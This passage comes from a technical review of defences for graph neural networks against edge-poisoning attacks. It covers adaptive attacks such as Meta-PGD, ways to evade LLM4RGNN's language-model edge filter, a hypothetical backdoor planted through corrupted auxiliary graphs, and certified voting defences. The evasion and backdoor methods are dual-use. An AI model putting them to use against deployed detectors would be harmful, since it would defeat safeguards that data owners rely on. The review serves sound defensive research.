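ProGAP's detector learns only from projected gradient edges, so its main results all measure transfer to other attacks. Besides Metattack and GraD, Xue and colleagues used Heuristic, an attack they describe as based on the data's distribution. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the attack changed 50% of the edges, with ProGAP's detector trained on PubMed.

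| Attack | CiteSeer, GCN | CiteSeer, ProGAP | Cora-ML, GCN | Cora-ML, ProGAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack | 32.1 | 3.5 | 45.1 | 4.8 |
| Heuristic | 20.2 | 3.7 | 17.1 | 4.5 |
| GraD | 34.9 | 4.4 | 54.2 | 6.1 |

ProGAP's performance fell by similar amounts under all three attacks, although these harm a GCN to very different degrees. LLM4RGNN also coped with DICE, and Lee and Park showed that a purifier trained on random edges can withstand optimised attacks made after training. PA-GNN's result against Nettack is consistent with these findings. Together, these results suggest that a detector does not need examples of the attack it will face, as long as that attack and the one used in training both add edges between nodes that do not belong together.

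Nearly all the attacks in these tests work in a similar way. The tests leave out the link-prediction attack that raises clustering instead of lowering it, and the simple degree-based attack that did well against defended models in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark. Success against several gradient-based attacks is therefore weaker evidence of general protection than the number of attacks suggests.

The choice of training attack matters more when homophily changes. The table gives the percentage of targets that an undefended GCN misclassified in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark when the attack made one change per target before training. FGA is a targeted attack that selects edges by the gradient of the loss.

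| Attack | Cora | Chameleon | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 33.5 | 7.9 | 2.8 |
| Projected gradient | 31.7 | 53.5 | 52.3 |
| FGA | 30.0 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| Simple degree-based attack | 15.5 | 35.6 | 34.7 |

Nettack was the strongest of these attacks on Cora and by far the weakest on the heterophilous graphs, where even the simple attack did more damage. A defender who created training examples by running Nettack on a heterophilous auxiliary graph would mostly collect harmless edges. The detector might still work, since random edges can make useful examples, but nobody appears to have tried training one this way.

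### The missing controls

The best test of domain similarity comes from GraphGLOW, which was not designed to detect attacks. For each of seven target graphs, Zhao and colleagues trained GraphGLOW's structure learner once on other graphs of the same kind and once on graphs of a different kind, with Facebook networks as sources for citation networks and vice versa. Average accuracy across the targets was 73.9% both times, compared with 71.1% for a GCN.

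Zhao and colleagues also replaced the trained structure learner with fixed formulas. Linking nodes by the dot product of their representations gave an average of 72.4%, so a rule with no training on other graphs achieved almost half of the gain. The trained learner produced graphs with higher homophily than the original Facebook networks, and they suggest that this preference for homophily is part of what transfers. If so, the learner may have learned a general rule to connect similar nodes, which it could have learned from almost any source graph. Without tests on inserted edges, we don't know whether the same holds for detecting attacks.

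The experiments on PA-GNN, ProGAP and LLM4RGNN include no deliberately unrelated auxiliary graph, such as a protein network or an artificial graph with random features. If a detector trained on such a graph worked as well as one trained on a similar graph, similarity of domain would not explain why these defences succeed. Xue and colleagues' product networks come closest to this control, but linked nodes tend to be alike in both these and the citation networks.

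Research on this problem also lacks a graded measure of how much the source and target graphs differ. Researchers could compare the two by average degree, homophily and the distribution of feature similarity over their edges, and check which difference best predicts a loss in detection. Existing graphs differ in several of these properties at once. Chameleon has about 32 edges per node by the usual count and Squirrel about 83, so a detector could fail on them because of their density as well as their heterophily. Rewiring one graph step by step, so that its homophily falls while every node keeps its degree, would separate the two effects.

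For attacks, the equivalent experiment would train one detector on each attack and test every detector on every attack, using the same graphs and thresholds throughout. The shares of adversarial and genuine edges removed would show whether a detector detects a new attack's edges or just deletes more of the graph.

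## Attackers who know the defence or reach its clean graphs

In nearly all the experiments so far, the attacker chose edges to damage an undefended GNN, and the researchers then tested a defence against the same edges. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account when choosing edges. An attacker can also corrupt the clean graphs before the defence learns from them.

### Seven defences under adaptive attack

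*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, by Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, is the main study of adaptive attacks on GNNs. They sorted 49 published defences by approach and, before running any experiments, picked seven to attack, usually the most cited of each kind. The seven, which do not include PA-GNN, are Jaccard filtering, GCN-SVD, Pro-GNN, GNNGuard, RGCN, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC.

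Mujkanovic and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the data, the model and every detail of the defence, and is limited only by the number of edges changed. They attacked each defence both before and after training. In some attacks they targeted single nodes with 1 to 25 neighbours and could change up to twice as many edges as the target had, and in others they targeted the whole test set. They used CiteSeer and a graph they call Cora-ML, although its size matches the reduced Cora.

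### How to adapt an attack

The simplest adaptive attack searches only among edges that the defence keeps. Against Jaccard filtering, Nettack only has to skip pairs of dissimilar nodes. A first working version of this attack took about half an hour to develop.

GCN-SVD took three days. Its simplified adjacency matrix, $A_r$, leaves out most of the edges Nettack would choose. Gradients are of little use either, because the singular value decomposition reacts erratically to small changes. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore replaced the decomposition, during the search only, with an approximation that has stable gradients. If $\Delta A$ contains the attacker's changes and $v_1, \dots, v_r$ are the strongest eigenvectors of $A$, then

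$$(A + \Delta A)_r \approx A_r + \Delta A \odot W, \qquad W_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(Q_{ii} + Q_{jj}\right), \qquad Q = \sum_{k=1}^{r} v_k v_k^\top.$$

The number $Q_{ii}$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of a change to node $i$'s edges survives the simplification. If it is 0.9 for two well-connected nodes and 0.02 for two ordinary ones, a false edge between the well-connected nodes keeps 90% of its weight, while one between the ordinary nodes keeps 2%. So the strongest attacks on GCN-SVD joined nodes of very high degree, whereas Nettack usually joins low-degree nodes.

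Other defences needed different changes, but in every case the attacker simplified the defence only while searching for edges, and the final test used the complete defence.

| Defence | Main changes to the attack |
|---|---|
| Jaccard filtering | skip pairs that the filter would delete |
| GCN-SVD | replace the decomposition with a fixed weight for each pair |
| Pro-GNN | leave out the low-rank term; use several surrogates trained from different random seeds |
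| GNNGuard | compute gradients even for edges below the similarity cut-off; avoid divisions by tiny numbers |
| RGCN | avoid divisions by tiny numbers when differentiating through training |
| GRAND | use one random copy of the features per training step, with the same random seed every time |
| Soft-Median-GDC | measure each node's distance to all nodes, so that every possible edge has a gradient |

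For poisoning, Mujkanovic and colleagues also developed Meta-PGD, which combines Metattack's differentiation through training with the fractional changes of the projected gradient attack. Let $P$ contain a fractional change for every pair of nodes, and let $\theta^*(A+P)$ be the weights after training on the changed graph. Each step of the attack is

$$P \leftarrow \Pi\left(P + \alpha\,\nabla_P\, L_{\text{atk}}\left(f_{\theta^*(A+P)}(A+P)\right)\right),$$

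where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ projects the changes back onto the budget. After the last step, the attacker draws 100 sets of whole changes and keeps the most damaging one. Metattack cannot take back an edge once it has chosen it, but Meta-PGD can revise its early choices. It sometimes makes no progress when it starts from an unchanged graph, so the attacks on GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC started from edges that already worked against Pro-GNN.

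Attacks on single nodes often needed no gradient. The most effective method was usually to test every possible edge change near the target on the defended model, keep the most damaging one, and repeat.

### How much robustness remained

To compare defences without choosing one budget, Mujkanovic and colleagues measured how far each stayed above a plain neural network that ignores edges. If $c(b)$ is the defence's accuracy under the strongest attack with budget $b$, and $a$ is the plain network's accuracy, the score for attacks on the whole test set is proportional to

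$$\int_0^{b_0} \left(c(b) - a\right)\,db,$$

where $b_0$ is the budget at which the defence becomes no better than the plain network. Beyond that point, the defender would do better to discard the graph. For attacks on single nodes, the score is the ordinary area under the accuracy curve.

Replacing edges chosen to attack a GCN with edges adapted to each defence lowered these scores by 40% on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Under the strongest attacks on the whole test set, almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others were about equally good. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, but it was smaller than their designers had reported. GRAND did well on CiteSeer but not on Cora-ML.

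GCN-SVD did by far the worst. On Cora-ML, its accuracy was 24% when attackers could change 2.5% of the edges before training, and 9% when they could change 5% after training. A model that ignored the graph would have been much more accurate.

The comparison was fair to the defences. Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned each defence for robustness, which improved most of them, and did the same for the GCN. An attack also gives only an upper bound on a defence's robustness, since a better attack may exist. Researchers have refined attacks on GCNs for years, so attacks on the defences probably have more room to improve.

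Another test used OGB-arXiv, a graph with about 170,000 nodes, and a filter that deletes edges between nodes with low cosine similarity. The filter helped against edges chosen to attack a GCN, but under an adaptive attack it did slightly worse than no defence.

Mujkanovic and colleagues released the altered graphs as a quick test for new defences. A defence that fails on any of them is not robust, but passing the whole test is only weak evidence that it is. GCN-SVD would have passed part of the test if the collection had left out the graphs designed specifically to attack it.

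### Why a learned detector has the same weakness

A detector trained on attacked graphs is still a filter. If $d_{uv}$ is its score for an edge and $\tau$ the threshold for keeping the edge, an informed attacker solves the usual poisoning problem with one more condition:

$$d_{uv} \ge \tau \quad \text{for every inserted edge } (u,v).$$

The condition excludes most harmful pairs, but the attacker needs only a few. If a detector rejected 99% of the unconnected pairs in the reduced Cora, about 31,000 would remain, over 120 times as many as an attacker with a 5% budget needs. We can learn little about those 31,000 pairs from a high detection rate on Metattack's edges, because Metattack did not search for edges the detector would miss. The remaining pairs may do less harm, since many of them probably join similar nodes of the same class, but experiments are needed to measure how much damage they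 can do.

How hard it is to adapt an attack depends on what determines the edge score. In LLM4RGNN, an edge's rating depends only on the texts of its two nodes, so the attacker can make a fixed list of permitted pairs and run an ordinary attack restricted to them, much as with Jaccard filtering. ProGAP's structural score is harder to anticipate because it depends on every other edge in the graph and on prompts that the defender trains after the attack. Its hard threshold also blocks gradients, so a gradient attack that doesn't account for the threshold would fail and make the defence look stronger than it is.

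An attacker trying to defeat PA-GNN would look for neighbours that receive high attention. Each attention head ranks neighbours in the same order for every node, so an attacker who knew the ranking could connect the same few highly ranked nodes to many targets. However, fine-tuning on the poisoned graph would change the ranking somewhat.

PA-GNN and ProGAP look only for inserted edges, but Mujkanovic and colleagues found that deletions were unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. If PA-GNN or ProGAP blocks an attacker's insertions, the attacker could delete edges instead, which neither defence can undo.

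Attackers could learn a great deal about these three defences, although real attackers rarely know everything about a defence, as Mujkanovic and colleagues acknowledge. The code for all three is public, and Zhang and colleagues planned to publish the 26,518 rated edges used to tune LLM4RGNN's local model. With these edges, an attacker could tune a similar model without paying for GPT-4 ratings.

### LLM4RGNN against edges its own model accepts

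Zhang and colleagues tested LLM4RGNN against an attacker with access to the tuned Mistral-7B model. The attacker inserted only edges that the model rated 4 or higher, so that the defence would not remove them. The test used PubMed at rates of 5% and 10%. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Clean | 5% | 10% | With LLM4RGNN, clean | With LLM4RGNN, 5% | With LLM4RGNN, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
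| GCN | 85.6 | 84.2 | 81.5 | 86.2 | 84.7 | 84.8 |
| RGCN | 85.8 | 84.5 | 82.7 | 86.4 | 85.4 | 85.6 |
| SimP-GCN | 87.3 | 86.2 | 85.9 | 87.5 | 86.4 | 86.1 |

LLM4RGNN helped in every case, but the attack had done little damage. The undefended GCN lost only 4 points at a rate of 10%, whereas ordinary Metattack at the same rate reduced undefended GNNs on PubMed from about 85% to between 67% and 70%. Either the edges that the model accepts are much less harmful, as Zhang and colleagues argue, or the attack was poor at finding the harmful ones.

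Two comparisons suggest that the adaptive attack was weak. DICE, which uses no optimisation, lowered the same GCN's accuracy by 2.8 points at a rate of 10%, only slightly less than the adaptive attack did. Harmful edges that the model accepts also seem easy to find on PubMed. When Metattack changed 10% of the edges without taking the defence into account, the defence failed to remove about 1,700 of its 4,400 edges. An attacker could generate more edges this way and keep those the model rates highly, or limit Meta-PGD to permitted pairs. Zhang and colleagues do not say how their attacker chose among the permitted edges.

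At the reported 0.64 seconds per rating, an attacker would need almost four years to rate all 194 million pairs of nodes in PubMed one at a time with the language model. But the attacker could train a small network to predict the ratings, as LLM4RGNN does, and check only the most promising pairs with the language model.

LLM4RGNN's local model removed none of the inserted edges, yet a GCN with the defence was almost as accurate as under ordinary Metattack at the same rate (84.8% compared with 85.0%). Most of the recovery must therefore come from the many edges that the defence adds, perhaps along with the removal of some genuine edges between classes. The attacker did not try to interfere with the step that adds edges. Inserted edges rated 5 or 6 would serve as examples of good edges for the network that predicts new ones.

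The threshold could also change the outcome. Zhang and colleagues report that the defence did not remove edges rated 4, so its threshold must have been 3 or lower. With a threshold of 4, the attacker would have needed ratings of at least 5.

PubMed is also a poor choice for this test, because the local model misses many adversarial edges there even without an adaptive attack. An adaptive attack on the Arxiv sample, where the model removes nearly all of Metattack's edges, would show much more clearly how LLM4RGNN performs against an attacker who knows how to avoid its filter.

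### ProGAP's adaptive test

Xue and colleagues define an attacker who knows ProGAP's detector, its prompts and the classifier, and report that ProGAP withstands such attacks. The table gives the accuracies they report, in percent, after adaptive poisoning. GNNGuard and Soft-Median-GDC ran out of memory on PubMed.

| Model | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 59.7 | 45.6 | 82.5 | 64.8 |
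| GCN-SVD | 56.7 | 45.9 | 79.5 | 67.4 |
| GNNGuard | 62.1 | 48.8 | – | 66.7 |
| GRAND | 45.7 | 49.5 | 80.7 | 27.8 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 63.7 | 59.8 | – | 70.4 |
| ProGAP | 72.1 | 67.7 | 84.6 | 75.6 |

ProGAP came first on all four graphs, by 2 to 8 points. But Xue and colleagues describe the attacks as "targeting classical defenses", which suggests that the attacker chose edges to defeat the older defences, not ProGAP. They do not state how many edges the attacker could change, or how the attack handled ProGAP's threshold and prompts. They cite Mujkanovic and colleagues for the attack, Greedy-Grad-Descent, which appears from its name to be a greedy search. Greedy attacks tend to be weaker than attacks that can revise their choices.

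The result for GCN-SVD is a further reason for doubt. An existing attack tailored to GCN-SVD pushed its accuracy on a version of Cora below 24% by changing 2% of the edges, yet in ProGAP's comparison GCN-SVD did about as well as a plain GCN. The attack budget in that comparison cannot have been tiny, because the GCN lost 19 points on Cora-ML. So the comparison's attack on GCN-SVD was either not tailored to it or much less effective than the existing one. GRAND's 27.8% accuracy on Cora-ML looks like a different problem. It was the same under poisoning and evasion, with a standard deviation of only 0.02 points, as one would expect from a model that gives almost every node the same label.

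There is slight evidence that the edges were better suited to ProGAP than Metattack's are. On Cora-ML, they left the GCN at 64.8%, whereas Metattack at a rate of 50% left it at 38.9%. But they left ProGAP at 75.6%, slightly below the 77.3% that its PubMed-trained version reached under the same Metattack attack. CiteSeer shows the same pattern. The differences for ProGAP are small compared with the variation between runs, and Xue and colleagues do not say which of their detectors they used. Still, less harm to the GCN and more to ProGAP is what one would expect if knowing the defence helps the attacker.

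On PubMed, the test says almost nothing about robustness, since the undefended GCN lost only 1.4 points.

A convincing test would run Meta-PGD through all of ProGAP, with a smooth function replacing the threshold and the prompts retrained at every step. An alternative that needs less compute would be to try single edge changes near a target and keep those that do the most harm after purification.

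### Corrupting the clean graphs

PA-GNN, ProGAP and LLM4RGNN all assume that the auxiliary graph is clean. The defender usually cannot verify this, for the same reason they cannot verify the target graph. If an attacker has already inserted edges into the auxiliary graph, the defender will label those edges as genuine.

The damage depends on whether the defender's own attack inserts similar edges. Suppose an attacker has added 500 edges to an auxiliary graph, and the defender then adds 1,000 edges of the same kind and labels them as adversarial. A detector that cannot tell the two groups apart will learn to give such edges a one-in-three probability of being genuine. With a threshold of one half, it will still remove them, so the attacker gains little.

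Suppose the attacker's 500 edges all lead to documents that contain an unusual pair of words, and the defender's attack adds no such edges. Every example with this feature then has the label "genuine", so the detector can learn to accept any edge that has it. This is a backdoor, a hidden rule that doesn't affect ordinary inputs but lets the attacker control the model with a chosen signal. The detector would perform normally in tests on Metattack's edges, but the attacker could later poison a target graph by connecting its nodes to documents with those two words.

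*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites backdoor attacks on GNNs from 2021 and 2023. Xue and colleagues cite a 2025 attack on graph prompts that two of them helped to develop, but they did not test ProGAP against it. No known experiment corrupts the auxiliary graph or the trained detector of PA-GNN, ProGAP or LLM4RGNN.

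ProGAP is probably the most exposed of the three. Xue and colleagues expect a provider to train a model on a large graph and users to apply it to their own graphs. Many users would then depend on one detector whose training data they may never see. Training on the target graph cannot remove a backdoor from the detector, because its weights stay frozen. A backdoor cannot change the similarity score, which is a fixed formula. If the similarity and structural scores had equal weight, an edge between nodes with no features in common could score at most 0.5, even if a backdoor gave it a perfect structural score. The threshold would determine whether that edge is kept.

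Fine-tuning in PA-GNN could weaken a backdoor, just as it may weaken the useful knowledge about adversarial edges. The attacker may have to corrupt more than one source if the auxiliary graphs come from independent sources, but one is enough if the graphs are pieces of one large graph, as with PubMed and Reddit.

LLM4RGNN has some protection against false edges in its auxiliary graph, because the defender discards any GPT-4 rating that conflicts with the edge's label. A false edge between two unrelated papers would be labelled "genuine" but get a low rating, so the defender would exclude it from the training set. An attacker would have more success tampering with the texts, the published ratings or the tuned model.

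A defender who trains on an attacked version of the target graph instead of auxiliary graphs faces a similar danger. Adversarial training teaches a GNN to give correct answers on attacked graphs. If the graph is already poisoned, the GNN learns to be robust around the wrong graph, which may reinforce the attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues left adversarial training out of their study partly for this reason.

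### Guarantees that do not depend on recognising edges

A certified defence guarantees that no attack within a given budget can change a prediction, whatever the attacker knows. Li and colleagues argue that defences without such guarantees soon fail against adaptive attacks. They list PA-GNN among those already broken, citing Mujkanovic and colleagues, who did not attack it.

Their own method, PGNNCert, divides the edges of the training graph into $S$ groups. A hash function assigns each edge to a group by turning the identifiers of its two nodes into an apparently random number. Each group keeps all the nodes but only its own edges. The defender trains a separate GNN on each group and classifies each node by a vote among the GNNs.

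Inserting or deleting an edge changes only one group, because the hash depends on nothing but that edge's own nodes. It can therefore change at most one vote. If the winning class $a$ has $n_a$ votes and the runner-up $b$ has $n_b$, the prediction is safe against any

$$R = \left\lfloor \frac{n_a - n_b - \mathbb{1}[a > b]}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changed edges. The term $\mathbb{1}[a > b]$ is 1 if class $a$ has the higher number and would lose a tie, and 0 otherwise. With 50 groups and a vote of 35 to 10, no attacker can change the prediction by changing 12 edges, even with full knowledge of the hash function and the training method. A unanimous vote is safe against nearly 25 changes, which is about the most that 50 groups can certify.

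A variant treats every link as two edges in opposite directions and assigns edges to groups by their starting node. A fake node's outgoing edges therefore affect only one group, however many the attacker adds. But in node classification, the method counts each changed link between existing nodes twice, which halves the number of such changes it can certify.

These numbers are large for an attack on one node, where Nettack often needs only a few edges, but small for an attack on a whole graph, since 25 changes on PubMed is a rate of 0.06%. With 50 groups, a GCN's accuracy fell moderately, from 73% to 68% on Cora-ML and from 86% to between 83% and 85% on PubMed, and did not fall on CiteSeer. Training takes about 50 times as much compute as training one GNN, although the defender can train all the GNNs in parallel.

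Li and colleagues also ran Metattack beyond the certified limit. With 60 groups on Cora-ML, 40 changes lowered accuracy only from 67.5% to 66.1%. This is weak evidence of robustness because Metattack did not take the voting scheme into account, and adaptive attacks have overturned similar evidence for other defences. The certified guarantee does not depend on this result.

### When a certificate is worth having

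Changes to edges cannot affect a plain neural network that ignores them, so a certified GNN is useful only where its guaranteed accuracy exceeds the plain network's accuracy. Gosch, Chen and colleagues show in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* that PGNNCert's guaranteed accuracy under edge changes does not exceed it.

This is because citation networks have too few edges to divide. Splitting the 7,981 edges of Cora-ML into 50 groups leaves about 160 per group for 2,810 nodes, so most nodes in a group have no neighbours. Each GNN then works much like a plain network, but the few remaining edges add some misleading information. On Cora-ML, the vote became less accurate than a plain network at about 30 groups. On CiteSeer, a plain network was more accurate than an undivided GCN even without an attack (70.4% compared with 67.5%), so certifying this GCN against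 changed edges would be pointless.

Gosch and colleagues solve this by adding new edges to each group. They train a GNN on the group's few edges and use it to predict every node's class. Then they connect pairs of nodes that the GNN assigns to the same class with high confidence, adding up to 20 times as many edges as the original graph had, and train a second GNN on the result. The new edges depend only on the features, the labels and that group's edges, so a false edge still affects only one vote. The method does not try to detect adversarial edges and needs no examples of them.

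Enriching the groups in this way let Gosch and colleagues use 800 of them, which raises the highest possible guarantee to 400 changed edges, a rate of 5% on Cora-ML and 0.9% on PubMed. Only nodes with a nearly unanimous vote can have a guarantee that large, and the share of nodes with a guarantee shrinks as the budget grows.

The remaining advantage over ignoring the graph can be small. For three types of GNN, the accuracy before any attack was about 76%, probably on Cora-ML, where a plain network that ignores the graph reached 74.0% and an undivided GCN 78.8%. If so, their advantage over the plain network was only about two points. There is more to gain on PubMed, where the undivided GCN was more than ten points ahead of the plain network. The tests also used labels for 30% of the nodes, which helps a plain network. With the much scarcer labels common in this field, edges would matter more,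 but the GNNs that vote would also be harder to train.

The defender must train two GNNs for each of 800 groups, which takes considerable computation, and the search for new edges does not scale to OGB-arXiv. The method also depends on homophily, because it connects nodes that seem to belong to the same class. However, a version that divides the labels as well as the edges defends against falsified labels, which none of the edge detectors can identify.

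A defender could in principle combine a certificate with a detector, but only if the detector judges each pair of nodes separately. Jaccard filtering and LLM4RGNN's removal step both do this, as long as the defender fixes the threshold in advance and the features or texts are trustworthy. If the defender deleted edges this way before dividing the graph into groups, the guarantee would still hold, because a false edge would still affect only one group. ProGAP's structural score depends on the whole graph, so one false edge could change which edges the detector removes in many groups, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Nobody appears to have combined a certificate with LLM4RGNN.
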